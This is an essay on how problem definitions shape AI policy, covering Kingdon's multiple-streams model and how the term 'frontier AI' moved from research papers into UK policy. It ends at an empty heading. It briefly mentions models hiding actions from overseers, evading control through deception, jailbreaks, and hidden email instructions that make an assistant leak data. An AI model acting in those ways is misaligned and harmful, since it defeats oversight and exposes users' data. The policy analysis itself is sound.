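# Problem definition in AI policy: how terms such as frontier AI and systemic risk entered law, and whether they last

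## What a problem definition is

In the study of public policy, a problem definition is a statement of what is wrong, what causes it, who is responsible and what kind of remedy fits. Every law on artificial intelligence relies on one, even if its drafters don't state it. Since 2023, several governments have taken at least part of their problem definitions from AI safety researchers, who study how advanced AI systems could cause severe harm and how to prevent it. Summit declarations and statutes now express these definitions in terms such as "frontier AI" and "systemic risk".

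Suppose a company trains a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, and sells access to it. An employer uses the model to rank job applicants, and it marks down applicants from one ethnic group. On that description, the model is a product that discriminates. The case goes to an equal-employment or consumer-protection agency, and the duty to check results across groups falls mainly on the employer. Then a biologist finds that the same model gives real help with making a pathogen. Described this way, it is a weapon aid, and it concerns officials who work on health security or counter-terrorism. They want the developer to block certain answers and check who is asking, and they may also want firms that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers.

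A trade official may care about neither of these things and see the model as a strategic asset that a rival state wants. She therefore proposes export licences for chips and security rules for the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work). Her rules bind chip makers and cloud companies as well as the developer, whom she sees partly as someone to protect. Finally, a safety researcher reports that the model hid its actions from its overseers in tests, and describes it as a system that may escape control. That description supports creating a public body that can test models before release, and placing duties on the developer during training, before the model has any customers.

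All four descriptions can be true of one model at the same time, but they can call for different responses. A government that regards the model as a strategic asset has a reason to want the next one sooner, but fear of losing control of it is a reason for delay. An audit of hiring results would not detect risks involving pathogens.

### From condition to problem

Each of these descriptions involves a judgment as well as facts. Policy scholars distinguish a condition, which is how things are, from a problem. Conditions become problems "when we come to believe that we should do something about them", wrote John Kingdon, the political scientist whose model of how problems reach the agenda underlies much of this field. Knaggård quotes the line in *Framing the Problem* (2013). Imperial's *Lecture Notes*, for a course on policy analysis, define a problem as a gap between what is and what ought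 to be, and add that someone must also judge that the gap can be closed. Nobody can prevent an earthquake, so it isn't a problem in this sense, but the collapse of a building in one can be.

Drink-driving is a standard example. People long regarded it as a matter of individual morals. According to *Shaping Policy Change in Population Health*, it became a subject for government only when campaigners presented it as a social problem. Drink-driving itself was not new, but people had come to believe that the state should do something about it.

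Knaggård, who studied climate policy in Sweden and internationally from 1975 to 2007, argues that rising emissions, rising temperatures and storms mean nothing politically until someone connects them in a story in which human emissions cause warming, warming threatens societies, and emissions must therefore fall. This problem definition includes the goal of reducing emissions but leaves open whether to do so through a tax, a ban or a subsidy.

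Even a problem definition that leaves many policy options open still excludes others. Imperial gives the example of air pollution in American cities. Officials treated it as an environmental problem, so the Clean Air Act put technical controls on cars and other sources of emissions. If they had treated it as a transport or energy problem, he suggests, they might have turned to transport planning, the siting of industry and incentives for energy efficiency.

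### The parts of a definition

The political scientists David Rochefort and Roger Cobb proposed a list of what a problem definition contains. In Imperial's summary of their work, a definition first describes the problem, including how severe it is, whether it is an emergency, whether it is unprecedented or familiar, and whether it is growing, stable or shrinking. It also identifies which groups the problem affects and whether it touches people personally or only society at large. The definition then covers the causes, including whether someone intended the harm, whether anyone can fairly be blamed, and whether the causal chain is simple or complex. Finally, it addresses whether a remedy exists and whether people find it acceptable and affordable.

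The answer under each of these headings affects who handles the problem. On novelty, discrimination in hiring is familiar, so an existing agency can use existing law to deal with a model that discriminates. If loss of control over an AI system is unprecedented, somebody has to build an institution for it, and the people who described the problem are obvious candidates to staff it. Incidence matters too. In 2023 the case for worrying about loss of control rested on forecasts and laboratory tests, with almost no incidents to count, which gave expert judgement more weight than it would have in a debate about road deaths. The affected group in that case is everyone, and a group that broad doesn't usually have its own representatives at hearings.

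The remedy is perhaps the part outsiders most often overlook. By Imperial's test, a danger with no available remedy goes back to being a condition. Someone who wants a government to accept a new definition therefore has good reason to propose a measure it can adopt, such as a test, a reporting duty or a numerical threshold.

Such a list is probably not much use for prediction. It helps readers break a definition into parts and see which ones are vague, but it can't be used to work out which of two rival definitions will win. *Problem Definition, Agenda Access, and Policy Choice* (Rochefort and Cobb, 1993) itself called problem definition fundamental to policy making but still immature as an analytic construct.

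### Causal stories

Of the parts of a problem definition, cause most directly affects who ends up with a legal duty. Deborah Stone, another political scientist, sorted explanations of public problems into four "causal stories", according to whether someone acted on purpose and whether someone wanted the result. In a story of accident, such as a hurricane, neither is true. In a story of intent, someone acted on purpose and wanted the result. The textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories*, from Maricopa Community Colleges, gives the example of cigarette makers who kept selling after they had evidence of harm. In a story of inadvertence, someone acted on purpose but didn't want the result. For example, the American school law No Child Left Behind was meant to close gaps in achievement, but it also led schools to teach to the test and push art, history and music aside.

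In a mechanical cause, someone intends a result, but an agent without a will of its own produces it. Such an agent is "designed, programmed, or trained by humans to produce certain consequences". It can be a machine, or an official who applies a rule to the letter. The textbook's example is the false missile alert that Hawaii sent out in 2018. A human error set it off, and officials blamed the slow correction on a flaw in the alert system. That shifted blame from a person to equipment, and made redesign the natural remedy instead of discipline.

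Stone's wording seems to fit AI models closely, since developers do train them. But the fear behind "a system that may escape control" is that training produces behaviour its designers did not want, which puts the story somewhere between mechanism and inadvertence. The story can also become one of intent or accident. If a developer releases a model after its own tests have shown a danger, a critic can call the harm intentional, citing the cigarette makers as precedent, while a developer whose tests found nothing will call the same harm an accident.

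Causal stories can change in this way even when the underlying facts do not. *Measles, Media and Memory*, a study of newspaper coverage, found that after the vaccine was introduced, journalists first treated measles as an accident of nature. They then blamed people who did not understand vaccination and politicians who cut budgets without foreseeing the consequences, and finally people who deliberately spread or believed misinformation. Stone had associated inadvertence with liberal explanations and intent with conservative ones, and by that measure the coverage moved to the right. Vaccination policy moved the other way, towards more federal involvement and wider local authority to require the vaccine. So the causal story that dominates the press need not be the one that shapes the law, and a story's influence depends a good deal on who tells it and who hears it.

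### Attention, definition and law

Getting an issue on the agenda, defining it, and winning a particular law are three different achievements, though people often confuse them. The agenda is the set of subjects to which officials are giving serious attention. Weiss (1989), in *The powers of problem definition*, separates it from definition, which concerns how people think about a subject once they attend to it. Her case, federal paperwork in the United States, has little to do with AI, but it is useful partly because the facts were simple and hardly changed. Agencies needed information, and citizens hated filling in forms.

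Complaints about government forms followed the New Deal legislation of 1933, and surged again when the Second World War brought new data collection. Congress responded with the Federal Reports Act of 1942, which let the Bureau of the Budget refuse a form if another agency already collected the same data or if the request was plainly improper. The complaints had won attention and even a law, but the Act rested on the view that officials knew what they needed, that complainers failed to appreciate this, and that the only real fault was duplication. Weiss calls this the Government Intelligence definition. The bureau went on approving nearly every form for decades, and angry congressional hearings in 1965–66 and 1971 did not change this.

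After 1974 a rival view, which Weiss calls Paperwork Reduction, spread. It held that bureaucrats left to themselves would always ask for too much, and that people who complained about paperwork were right. President Gerald Ford told small-business owners that the government had 5,146 different forms. In 1976 he ordered agencies to cut the number by a tenth. They often did so by combining several short forms into one long one, so he then told them to cut the hours people spent filling in forms. Congress passed the Paperwork Reduction Act in 1980. Weiss estimates that changes in policy and procedure came four to seven years after the new definition, and that almost nobody opposed them.

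This is only one case, but it shows that the three achievements can happen decades apart. Weiss insists that nothing about the change was inevitable. She also observes that legislators can pass a law while disagreeing about what problem it solves, and that the dispute then resumes among the officials who carry it out. She counts a new definition as a result in itself. After the change, the government officially classed every standard question as "paperwork" and every answer as a "burden", even when a citizen was applying for a benefit.

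A definition can also take hold out of public view. Knaggård counts one as successful when people in the political system take it as given, and a scientist may achieve this by persuading only some junior civil servants, who then pass it upwards. Some evidence from AI policy points the same way. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, reports a 2024 study by Schiff of social media and the United States Congress. Overall, public attention to AI led congressional attention. When Schiff separated the topics, the effect held for AI's economic side but disappeared for its ethical implications, although Congress was itself paying more attention to ethics. It seems the public can help put AI on the agenda without having much say in how the problem is defined.

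### Terms that the laws use

*Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review from the AI law research institute LawAI, collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. People use many of these terms interchangeably. A statutory definition, however, has to be a phrase that a court can apply, and it determines who has duties and what an agency may enforce. If a statute leaves a word undefined, courts in many countries read it in its ordinary sense, which may not be the sense that experts had in mind.

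A *foundation model* is an AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. A search engine, a coding tool and a tutoring service can all use the same model, so a flaw in it can appear in all three.

The European Union's AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI" for much the same thing. The Act focuses on what the model can do. It must perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and other companies must be able to build it into their own products. "Frontier AI", the central term at the 2023 British summit, is narrower and refers to the most capable models, those that might be dangerous.

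*Training compute* is the amount of calculation used to make a model, as opposed to running it afterwards. It appeals to lawmakers in large part because developers can estimate it before training begins, while most other facts about a model become known only later.

The unit is the *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Laws state the total as a power of ten, so 10^25 FLOP means a one followed by twenty-five zeros. FLOPS usually means operations per second, which measures a machine's speed, not the amount of computation that went into a model.

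A number like this is a proxy for what lawmakers worry about, and proxies become outdated. LawAI calls the result "governance misspecification". In the 1990s, American export controls defined a "high-performance computer" as one capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers got faster, officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade, and the controls became less effective at keeping computing power from adversaries.

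The main events from 2021 onwards run as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act |
| August 2021 | Researchers at Stanford University introduce the term "foundation model" |
| July 2023 | A group of researchers publishes a definition of frontier AI |
| October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI that contains a compute threshold |
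| November 2023 | The United Kingdom hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park |
| August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes the Biden order |
| January 2025 | The first International AI Safety Report appears |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53, a narrower law on frontier models |
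| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, also on frontier models |
| February 2026 | The second International AI Safety Report appears |
| August 2026 | The European Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models takes effect |

How did definitions written by a fairly small number of researchers get into laws and summit texts on both sides of the Atlantic? And do they last once a president revokes the order or a governor vetoes the bill that contained them?

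## The multiple-streams model of how problems reach the agenda

John Kingdon published *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* in 1984 to explain why the United States federal government takes up some subjects and ignores others. Political scientists have since applied his multiple-streams model to dozens of countries. It is useful for studying how researchers' definitions of AI risk got into law, because it covers the moment when officials join a problem to a proposal that somebody else has already written.

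Kingdon disagreed with the common view that policy is made in a sequence, in which officials notice a problem, civil servants work out the options, and a minister or legislature picks the best one. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain why in *Multiple streams analysis*. Political attention jumps quickly between subjects, while a workable proposal for major change takes far longer to develop. If a government waited until it noticed a problem to look for answers, attention would often have moved on before it finished. So somebody has to prepare proposals in advance, without knowing when anyone will want them.

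Kingdon drew on the "garbage can" model of organisations, which Cohen, March and Olsen published in 1972. In their account, members of an organisation come and go, don't quite know what they want, and understand little of the process as a whole. They throw problems, favourite solutions and occasions for making a decision into the same bin, and the outcome depends a good deal on which of these happen to be in it at the same time. Kingdon replaced the bin with three streams that run through government more or less separately.

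### Problems, policies and politics

The problem stream holds the conditions that officials might come to treat as problems. Officials learn about these conditions partly from indicators, which are routine measurements such as the unemployment rate. A change in an indicator usually matters more than its level. Cairney and Zahariadis point out that 10 per cent unemployment attracts little notice in a country where it is always 10 per cent, but a jump from 6 to 10 per cent attracts attention.

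Officials also react to focusing events, which are sudden and visible, such as a plane crash. Kingdon thought these seldom hold attention for long unless they confirm a worry "already in the back of people's minds". Finally, officials respond to feedback on existing programmes. People who thought President Johnson's war on poverty had failed could conclude that he had spent too little, that poverty was too hard for government to tackle, or that government was itself the problem. Knaggård uses the term problem broker for someone who works to get officials to treat such signals as a problem.

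In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals. Kingdon included academics, congressional staff, interest-group analysts, and officials in planning and budget offices among these specialists. They try out ideas over lunch, in papers and at hearings, and they criticise, trim and recombine one another's ideas. Kingdon called this process softening up. The ideas that last tend to meet what Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer (2022), in *Travelling Far and Wide?*, call "criteria for survival". They are technically feasible and affordable, fit the specialists' values, and look likely to win a majority among politicians. Cairney and Zahariadis add that a proposal has an advantage if officials can carry it out under existing law. A proposal can meet all these criteria without being the best answer to any particular problem. Its supporters may even have devised it for a different problem, or to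 justify their own organisation's work.

The politics stream consists of the national mood, the balance of interest groups, and turnover in office. Kingdon used "national mood" to mean the climate of opinion as politicians perceive it, which can differ from poll results. It is perhaps the hardest part of the model to measure. Zahariadis has tried treating it as collective emotion, using interviews and archives to find out whether people at the time perceived a threat. Turnover is easier to observe. A new president or majority may welcome a proposal that the previous one rejected, even though the problem has not changed.

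### Windows, coupling and entrepreneurs

A policy window is a short period in which someone can attach a proposal to a problem that politicians want to act on. Some windows open on a schedule, with a budget or an election, and others open after a disaster. Scholars disagree about whether a change in the policy stream can also open one. Cairney and Zahariadis allow that a solution may open a window by becoming more acceptable, whereas Herweg and colleagues confine windows to the problem and politics streams. A new method of testing AI models could therefore open a window itself under the first view, but only help prepare for one under the second.

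Joining the streams is called coupling, and a policy entrepreneur is a person or group that invests time, money or reputation in it. The type of coupling depends on how the policy window opened. In consequential coupling, which follows a crisis, the entrepreneur has to show that a proposal addresses the problem that has drawn attention. In doctrinal coupling, which follows a change of government, the entrepreneur already has a proposal that suits the new leaders and needs a problem to justify it.

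Most attempts by policy entrepreneurs fail, so persistence helps, as does access to the officials who decide. Occasionally one person influences all three streams. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a study by Dudley of road congestion in London, in which the mayor held the political office, influenced how people defined the problem, and promoted a well-established solution. Herweg and colleagues note that entrepreneurs need not be wiser than the politicians they approach, and may have stumbled on their project or be pursuing it for their careers.

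Successful coupling only puts a proposal on the agenda. Later versions of the model add a "decision window", in which a politician assembles a majority through concessions and package deals. The wording of a definition can presumably change substantially at that stage.

### Ambiguity and uncertainty

Entrepreneurs can do all this only if the facts can support more than one view of what the problem is. Kingdon's model therefore assumes ambiguity, which Herweg and colleagues, quoting Feldman, define as "a state of having many ways of thinking about the same circumstances". Ambiguity differs from uncertainty, which is a lack of information that more research can reduce. Better data on infections made governments less uncertain about COVID-19 but could not settle whether to treat the pandemic mainly as a matter of public health, civil rights or the economy. Similarly, an exact measurement of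 how much an AI model helps with making a pathogen would not settle whether that danger deserves attention ahead of discrimination in hiring. If governments faced only uncertainty, research could settle the definition, and skill in framing would matter much less.

Hemesath and Wenzelburger (2026), in *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*, argue that Kingdon's idea of ambiguity covers only some cases. In their hypothetical example, the sea suddenly rises around a coastal city, and at first nobody knows the cause, which districts will flood, or even what to measure. They call this epistemic ambiguity, which comes from having too little information. Once data arrive, residents and officials dispute what the data mean and whether to build sea walls or restrict housing. This is interpretative ambiguity, the kind Kingdon had in mind, and more evidence can make it worse by giving each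 side something to cite.

Under epistemic ambiguity, the policy stream may contain no worked-out proposal, because specialists can't judge which responses are feasible for a problem they barely understand. Politicians may still feel they have to act, and Hemesath and Wenzelburger expect them to adopt "ad-hoc solutions", such as a precautionary restriction, a rule that guards against the worst outcome, a symbolic measure, or something copied from another field. One of their examples is the European moratorium on genetically modified organisms. They also expect trusted experts to gain influence when data are scarce, because there are no facts to contradict them, and expect some of these experts to argue that waiting is riskier than acting.

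AI policy in 2023 looks rather like this, at least for the most severe risks. If Hemesath and Wenzelburger are right, governments will have adopted borrowed or precautionary measures on the word of well-known scientists, and disputes will have grown as evidence came in. Kingdon's original version implies that specialists had already spent years refining the proposals. Hemesath and Wenzelburger say that their case is mainly an argument and still needs empirical testing. AI policy may not be a clear test between the two accounts, because a licensing scheme taken from aviation, for example, would be both an old proposal and an improvised one.

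### Tools that look for problems

Policy scholars often say that solutions chase problems, meaning that people who favor a solution look for problems it could address. Béland and Howlett, in *How Solutions Chase Problems*, discuss the term "instrument constituency" for a group that promotes a particular kind of solution, whatever the problem. It may include academics, bureaucrats, consultants and practitioners. Voß and Simons, in *Instrument constituencies*, observe that its members are devoted to the instrument and also make their living from it. Such a group can outlast any single law and operate in several countries.

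The usual example is emissions trading, in which a government caps total pollution and lets firms trade permits to pollute. *Innovation processes in governance* traces how this tool moved from air pollution policy in the United States to climate policy in the European Union, and concludes that the tool developed partly independently of the problems it was supposed to solve. According to *Instrument constituencies and the supply side of policy innovation*, promoters of emissions trading offered both better policy results and new positions for the people involved.

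Zahariadis compared privatisation in Britain, France and Germany and similarly found the same remedy attached to different concerns. In Britain, the main factor was a new government's unwillingness to invest in nationalised industries, while the French put more weight on competition.

Piross, who reviewed the case studies in *Instrument constituencies in the policy process*, warns of "oversupply", in which experts who concentrate on one instrument may stop looking for alternatives, and governments then get more of that instrument than they need. Béland and Howlett concede that there is only limited evidence that instrument constituencies exist and matter, so the idea is better treated as a hypothesis to test in each case than as an established finding.

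In AI policy, the obvious tools to ask about are tests of AI models and limits on training compute. People who test AI models for a living, however sincere, have a reason to prefer problem definitions that tests can address. If a group presents the same test first as protection against loss of control, then against biological weapons, then against a foreign rival, it is behaving like an instrument constituency. A group that sticks with one danger and changes its tools looks more like an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about causes and a policy aim.

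### American AI policy before the safety definitions

*Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) also applies Kingdon's categories to AI policy, in the period before researchers published their definition of frontier AI. It studies 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the United States government had listed as its key strategic texts on AI. The documents include White House strategies, agency reports, requests for information and international agreements, and total about 2,300 pages.

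Schiff drew up a codebook from earlier research, revised it substantially, and used it to code each paragraph that mentioned a focusing event, indicator, frame, problem or solution, over 4,100 in all. He also calculated percentages within each document so that a few long reports would not dominate the results.

Schiff sorted most of his codes according to two views of technology policy. On the traditional view, government uses technology to promote growth and national strength and relies on experts. On the transformative view, it pursues social aims such as reducing inequality and gives the public a say. Some subjects fell in between. For instance, agencies often discussed trust as a way to get people to adopt AI, so he classed it as a hybrid.

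Nearly 96 per cent of the focusing events and 84 per cent of the indicators were traditional. Newspapers had reported on biased facial recognition, wrongful arrests and self-driving car crashes, but very few of these incidents appear in the documents. Warnings about AI from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk hardly appear either.

Schiff found that innovation was the most-used frame in 40 of the 63 documents, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in 4, though ethics came up in 57 documents, compared with 59 for innovation and 37 for geopolitics. The problem agencies raised most often was the risk of missing out on AI's benefits. Just over half of the solutions involved cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and adoption, access to data, or training for workers. Experts also dominated. The public appears in 46 documents, but only 24 include concrete proposals to engage it.

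Schiff thinks the survival criteria may explain why ethics was less prominent in the recommendations than in the mission statements. Calls for redistribution or strict precaution probably went beyond what American policymakers would accept. Other proposals lacked a method. In 2019 the Commerce Department and its standards institute, NIST, reported broad agreement that AI standards should take account of ethics, but said it was "not clear how that should be done". Privacy fared better, perhaps because engineers believed they could fix it technically. The agencies' habits may also have mattered, since a highway safety agency knows how to deal with crashes but has no obvious way to address inequality.

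These explanations are provisional, as Schiff says. He did all the coding himself, and the documents come mainly from the executive branch, so Congress and private lobbying are largely missing. The study is still a useful baseline. None of the 16 problems in his results is catastrophe or loss of control, and the nearest are "safety" and "value alignment". He dropped problems that averaged no more than one mention per document, so some officials may have raised either concern, but neither can have been prominent.

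### From metaphor to prediction

The main complaint about the multiple-streams model is that most people who cite it don't really use it. Cairney and Zahariadis report a review by Jones and colleagues, who found that most references to the model were superficial and said little about its concepts. Cairney and Jones found that some of the more ambitious articles redefined Kingdon's terms so freely that their results were hard to compare with his. Superficial citation seems to have continued. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis counted 3,459 articles that cited the model between 2014 and 2022, and only 334 of them even claimed in their abstracts to apply, test or examine it.

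Used loosely, the model can explain any result, because an analyst can say that a window was open whenever a bill passed and closed whenever one failed. Sabatier, another policy theorist, complained that windows seem to appear from nowhere once the outcome is known. The separation of the streams is also doubtful in places. In a study of Texas schools policy, Robinson and Eller found the same people raising problems and solving them. The same may well be true of AI, where researchers who described a danger often also proposed the remedy. Herweg and colleagues answer that the streams only need to flow "as if" they were independent, but this saves the assumption mostly by making it very hard to refute.

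Some scholars have given a better reply by stating hypotheses that evidence could contradict. Herweg and colleagues offer 16 for autocracies. One is that the more a regime restricts the media, the more likely it is that only insiders will act as problem brokers. A heavily censored country where outside campaigners kept defining problems would count against it. Others are close to truisms, such as that proposals do better when the autocrat supports them.

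Cairney and Zahariadis propose five hypotheses, of which the most useful for AI is that an issue is more likely to reach the top of the agenda if skilled policy entrepreneurs can show, during an open window, that an existing solution already well received among specialists would solve it. A problem definition should therefore have a better chance if it comes with a ready policy instrument.

A researcher could test this by picking a window, such as the run-up to a summit, and listing the definitions of AI risk that were in circulation beforehand. They would record which definitions already had a published and reasonably detailed instrument before checking which ones entered the final text, to avoid calling the winner "ready" because it won. The hypothesis would be weakened if definitions without an instrument entered the text just as often. If the winning instruments dated from after the window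 opened, that would favour Hemesath and Wenzelburger's ad-hoc solutions instead.

The model has other testable implications. A change of government should alter which definitions succeed, even when the evidence about AI stays the same. Entrepreneurs who keep trying after a defeat and know the officials involved should do better than newcomers with equally good proposals. If Schiff's explanation is right, safety proposals that engineers know how to carry out should get further than general appeals to values. Because there are few AI statutes and summits to check, and their drafters often borrowed from one another, the evidence will come from the order of events in a few cases rather than from statistics.

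## How the term frontier AI was defined

The phrase "frontier AI" was in use for about five years before AI safety researchers made it a term for models that might be dangerous. For Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), Nerlich searched the *Oxford English Dictionary*, the news database Nexis, and Scopus, an index of academic articles, for the phrase. As an adjective, "frontier" means pioneering. One of the dictionary's examples, from 1955, is about guided missiles, but even that one emphasizes innovation.

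The first clear uses of "frontier AI" that Nerlich found in Nexis date from around 2018, and quite a few come from Chinese news sources. In March 2018, for example, *China Daily* reported that Wan Gang, the science minister, wanted experts to tackle "key and frontier AI-related science issues". Scopus returned nine articles. The earliest, a Chinese paper from 2019, proposed ethical guidelines for AI in medicine. Another Chinese paper from that year, about finance, counted expert systems as frontier technology, although programmers had been building them for decades.

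In these texts the phrase means little more than advanced research, and nobody uses it for a particular class of models. But Nerlich skimmed a noisy set of Nexis results and skipped from 2019 to 2023, so the search can't show when people worried about extreme risks adopted the phrase. They had adopted it by May 2023, when Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) "loosely" defined the frontier in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. A frontier model had to be close to or above the average capability of the best existing models, and also differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues argued that more capable models could do more kinds of harm, and that researchers understood unfamiliar models less well.

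Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) made danger part of the definition. It described frontier models as "highly capable foundation models" that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe ...". The paper's 24 authors came from think tanks, universities, AI companies and a law firm.

### What the definition includes

The restriction to foundation models excludes narrow systems, even plainly dangerous ones. Researchers had already used a drug-discovery system to search for the most toxic molecules, and it generated more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. That system isn't frontier AI under this definition. Anderljung and colleagues reason that someone who builds a tool for this purpose intends the harm or can foresee it, so existing law or a more targeted rule can deal with them. A general model does count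 if someone could fine-tune it (train it further on specialised data) to pose the same danger.

The most consequential word in the definition is "could". In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* did not consider any model then on the market to have capabilities this severe. A definition that required proven danger would have covered nothing, and no developer would have had to test a model until somebody had shown that it needed testing. The drawback is that whether a model counts as frontier AI now depends on a forecast. The paper advised regulators to assume that the next generation of leading models could qualify, and suggested a very large amount of training compute, such as 10^26 FLOP, as a rough first way to identify them.

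"Severe risks" means significant physical harm, or disruption of key functions of society on a global scale, through misuse or accident. The paper gives four examples of capabilities that might be dangerous enough. A model might produce disinformation tailored to each reader, carry out cyberattacks of unprecedented power, evade human control through deception, or let a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon. A model that marks down job applicants from a particular ethnic group falls outside the definition, however many employers use it. Anderljung and colleagues also call for urgent action on the risks of existing systems and present their proposals as an addition to it, though critics argue that the frontier label draws attention away from those harms.

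A model can also stop counting as frontier AI without changing, if society gets better at defending itself. For example, if DNA-synthesis firms screen their orders, a capability may no longer be dangerous enough to qualify the model.

### From the definition to regulation

None of this yet shows that governments should regulate developers. Many AI rules and proposals cover the settings where people use a model, such as policing or critical infrastructure, and a government could add more settings. The paper makes three further claims to explain why adding settings would not be enough.

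The first problem is that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. As developers add compute and data, a model's overall error rate falls fairly smoothly, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic or answering questions in Farsi, have seemed to appear suddenly. Some researchers call these jumps a mirage caused by all-or-nothing scoring, since a measure that gave partial credit would show steady progress. Anderljung and colleagues reply that all-or-nothing results are often what matter (a self-driving car either crashes or it doesn't), and that nobody knows in advance which partial-credit measure would predict them. Their case also rests on the fact that users keep finding new abilities after release, for instance by telling a model to reason step by step or by connecting it to a search engine.

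A regulator may not be able to list a model's dangerous uses beforehand. The remedy is to look for dangerous capabilities before release, have outside experts check, and repeat a lighter assessment afterwards, perhaps every three months. Developers would also tell the government which models are coming.

The paper also claims that nobody can yet reliably make a released model safe. Users get round a model's refusals with "jailbreak" prompts, and instructions hidden in an email can make an AI assistant leak its owner's data. The harm often depends on context that the developer never sees, since the same copywriting skill can be used for a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign. The paper proposes tying the terms of release to the assessed risk. If a model could help to create vaccines but also predict which pathogens would escape them, the developer might check customers' identities and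 restrict fine-tuning. If a model could design a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic and order its manufacture, the developer should not release it and should consider deleting it.

The last claim is that models proliferate. Training one of the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running it cost far less, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build one. When Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model that February, users posted them on several websites within a week. Thieves can also take a model before its developer releases it. The paper therefore recommends strong security and caution about publishing weights. It considers requiring a licence to develop a model as well as to release it, and compares this to the special certificate that American builders of experimental aircraft need before testing them.

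Anderljung and colleagues wanted to reserve licences for the highest-risk work, and thought that requiring them for the models of 2023 could be excessive. But they did not expect self-regulation to be enough, and wanted standards that a public authority could eventually enforce. Their proposal assumes that building a frontier model takes large resources. They concede that if millions of people could build one, governments might have to put more effort into regulating use and defending against attacks.

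Cairney and Zahariadis hypothesize that an issue does better when a solution is ready. This definition came with proposed solutions, but they were only partly ready. According to the paper, the field lacked a comprehensive set of tests for dangerous capabilities, which most of the other measures relied on. Licensing had a long record in aviation, medicines and banking, but none in AI.

### Doubts among the authors

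Some of the 24 authors preferred to define frontier development as work that aims at new and broad capabilities, whether or not anyone expects them to be dangerous. This is close to the definition in Shevlane and colleagues, and the two papers share seven authors.

If the definition of frontier AI depends on danger, a regulator has to estimate how dangerous a model might be before it knows whether its rules apply. Novelty is easier to observe, at least if it means something like using more compute than any model already in service. But a rule based on novelty would also cover harmless advances, and it could miss a smaller model whose abilities come from a better algorithm.

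Neither version was ready for a statute. Anderljung and colleagues say that theirs lacks "sufficient precision to be used for regulatory purposes", and none of the alternatives they consider in an appendix fully satisfies them. One of the colleagues, Jonas Schuett, had set out criteria for legal definitions of AI, which LawAI lists. Among other things, a definition should be precise and easy to apply. "Highly capable" has no scale, and in 2023 no rigorous method could establish before training whether a planned model would be dangerous. An expert regulator could keep a list of dangerous capabilities, but Anderljung and colleagues warn that the list might grow until it overburdened developers. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) still described the scope of frontier regulation as "particularly challenging" to define.

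### Official and company versions

The British government adopted the term "frontier AI" anyway. In April 2023 it announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. In *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, it promised research into safe development "while seizing the extraordinary opportunities" of these models. On 7 September it renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce. The Taskforce's *first progress report* (2023) gives "potentially significant frontier risks" as the reason.

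The accompanying announcement defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models with possible capabilities "sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security". Nerlich noticed that this definition reflects a blog post of 10 July rather than the paper itself. Anderljung, Schuett and Robert Trager had written the post, a summary of the paper, for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation to which all three belonged. Apart from the opening words, the government's official definition is identical to the one they had published two months earlier.

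Some contributors to the July paper later worked at the Taskforce or its successor. Divya Siddarth, an author of both the May and July papers, joined the Taskforce on secondment. Jade Leung, one of three authors credited with the July paper's writing and research, later became chief technology officer of the successor body, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. These appointments are weaker evidence of influence than the matching text, because both came after the paper and Siddarth's was to work on social evaluations.

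Four companies had meanwhile chosen a different definition. On 26 July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, defines a frontier model as a large-scale model that can perform a wide variety of tasks and exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. The definition doesn't include danger as a criterion, because the companies needed it as a rule for membership. Even for that purpose it was awkward, since on a strict reading only a company ahead of all the others would qualify. The Forum's *Our mission* now uses a looser test, under which a frontier model is a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been in wide use for at least a year.

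The July 2023 definition by Anderljung and colleagues depends on whether a model could be dangerous, while the Forum's depends on how capable it is compared with existing models. Suppose a small firm trains a model that is only as good as the world's best from three years earlier, but that can help a novice make a pathogen. It is frontier AI under the July 2023 definition but not under the Forum's, because older models in wide use are just as good. The Forum would count the world's best model even if thorough tests had found it harmless, while Anderljung and colleagues would have little reason to. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a guide for people who work on extreme risks, pointed out this difference in 2023 and warned that models behind the frontier could be dangerous too.

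Several later texts use the relative meaning. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit refer to general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the frontier by capability, but includes specialised models and multi-agent systems, some of which the 2023 restriction to foundation models would have excluded. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists relative capability, capability combined with risk, and "hype" as competing accounts of the term, and concludes that it has no agreed definition.

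The word "frontier" has spread more widely than any one definition of it, perhaps partly because of its connotations. According to *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, the word is well received in Washington, at least among Democrats, where it recalls Kennedy's New Frontier. Companies can also take it as a compliment to their engineers, and safety researchers can use it as a warning.

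### Who coined the term

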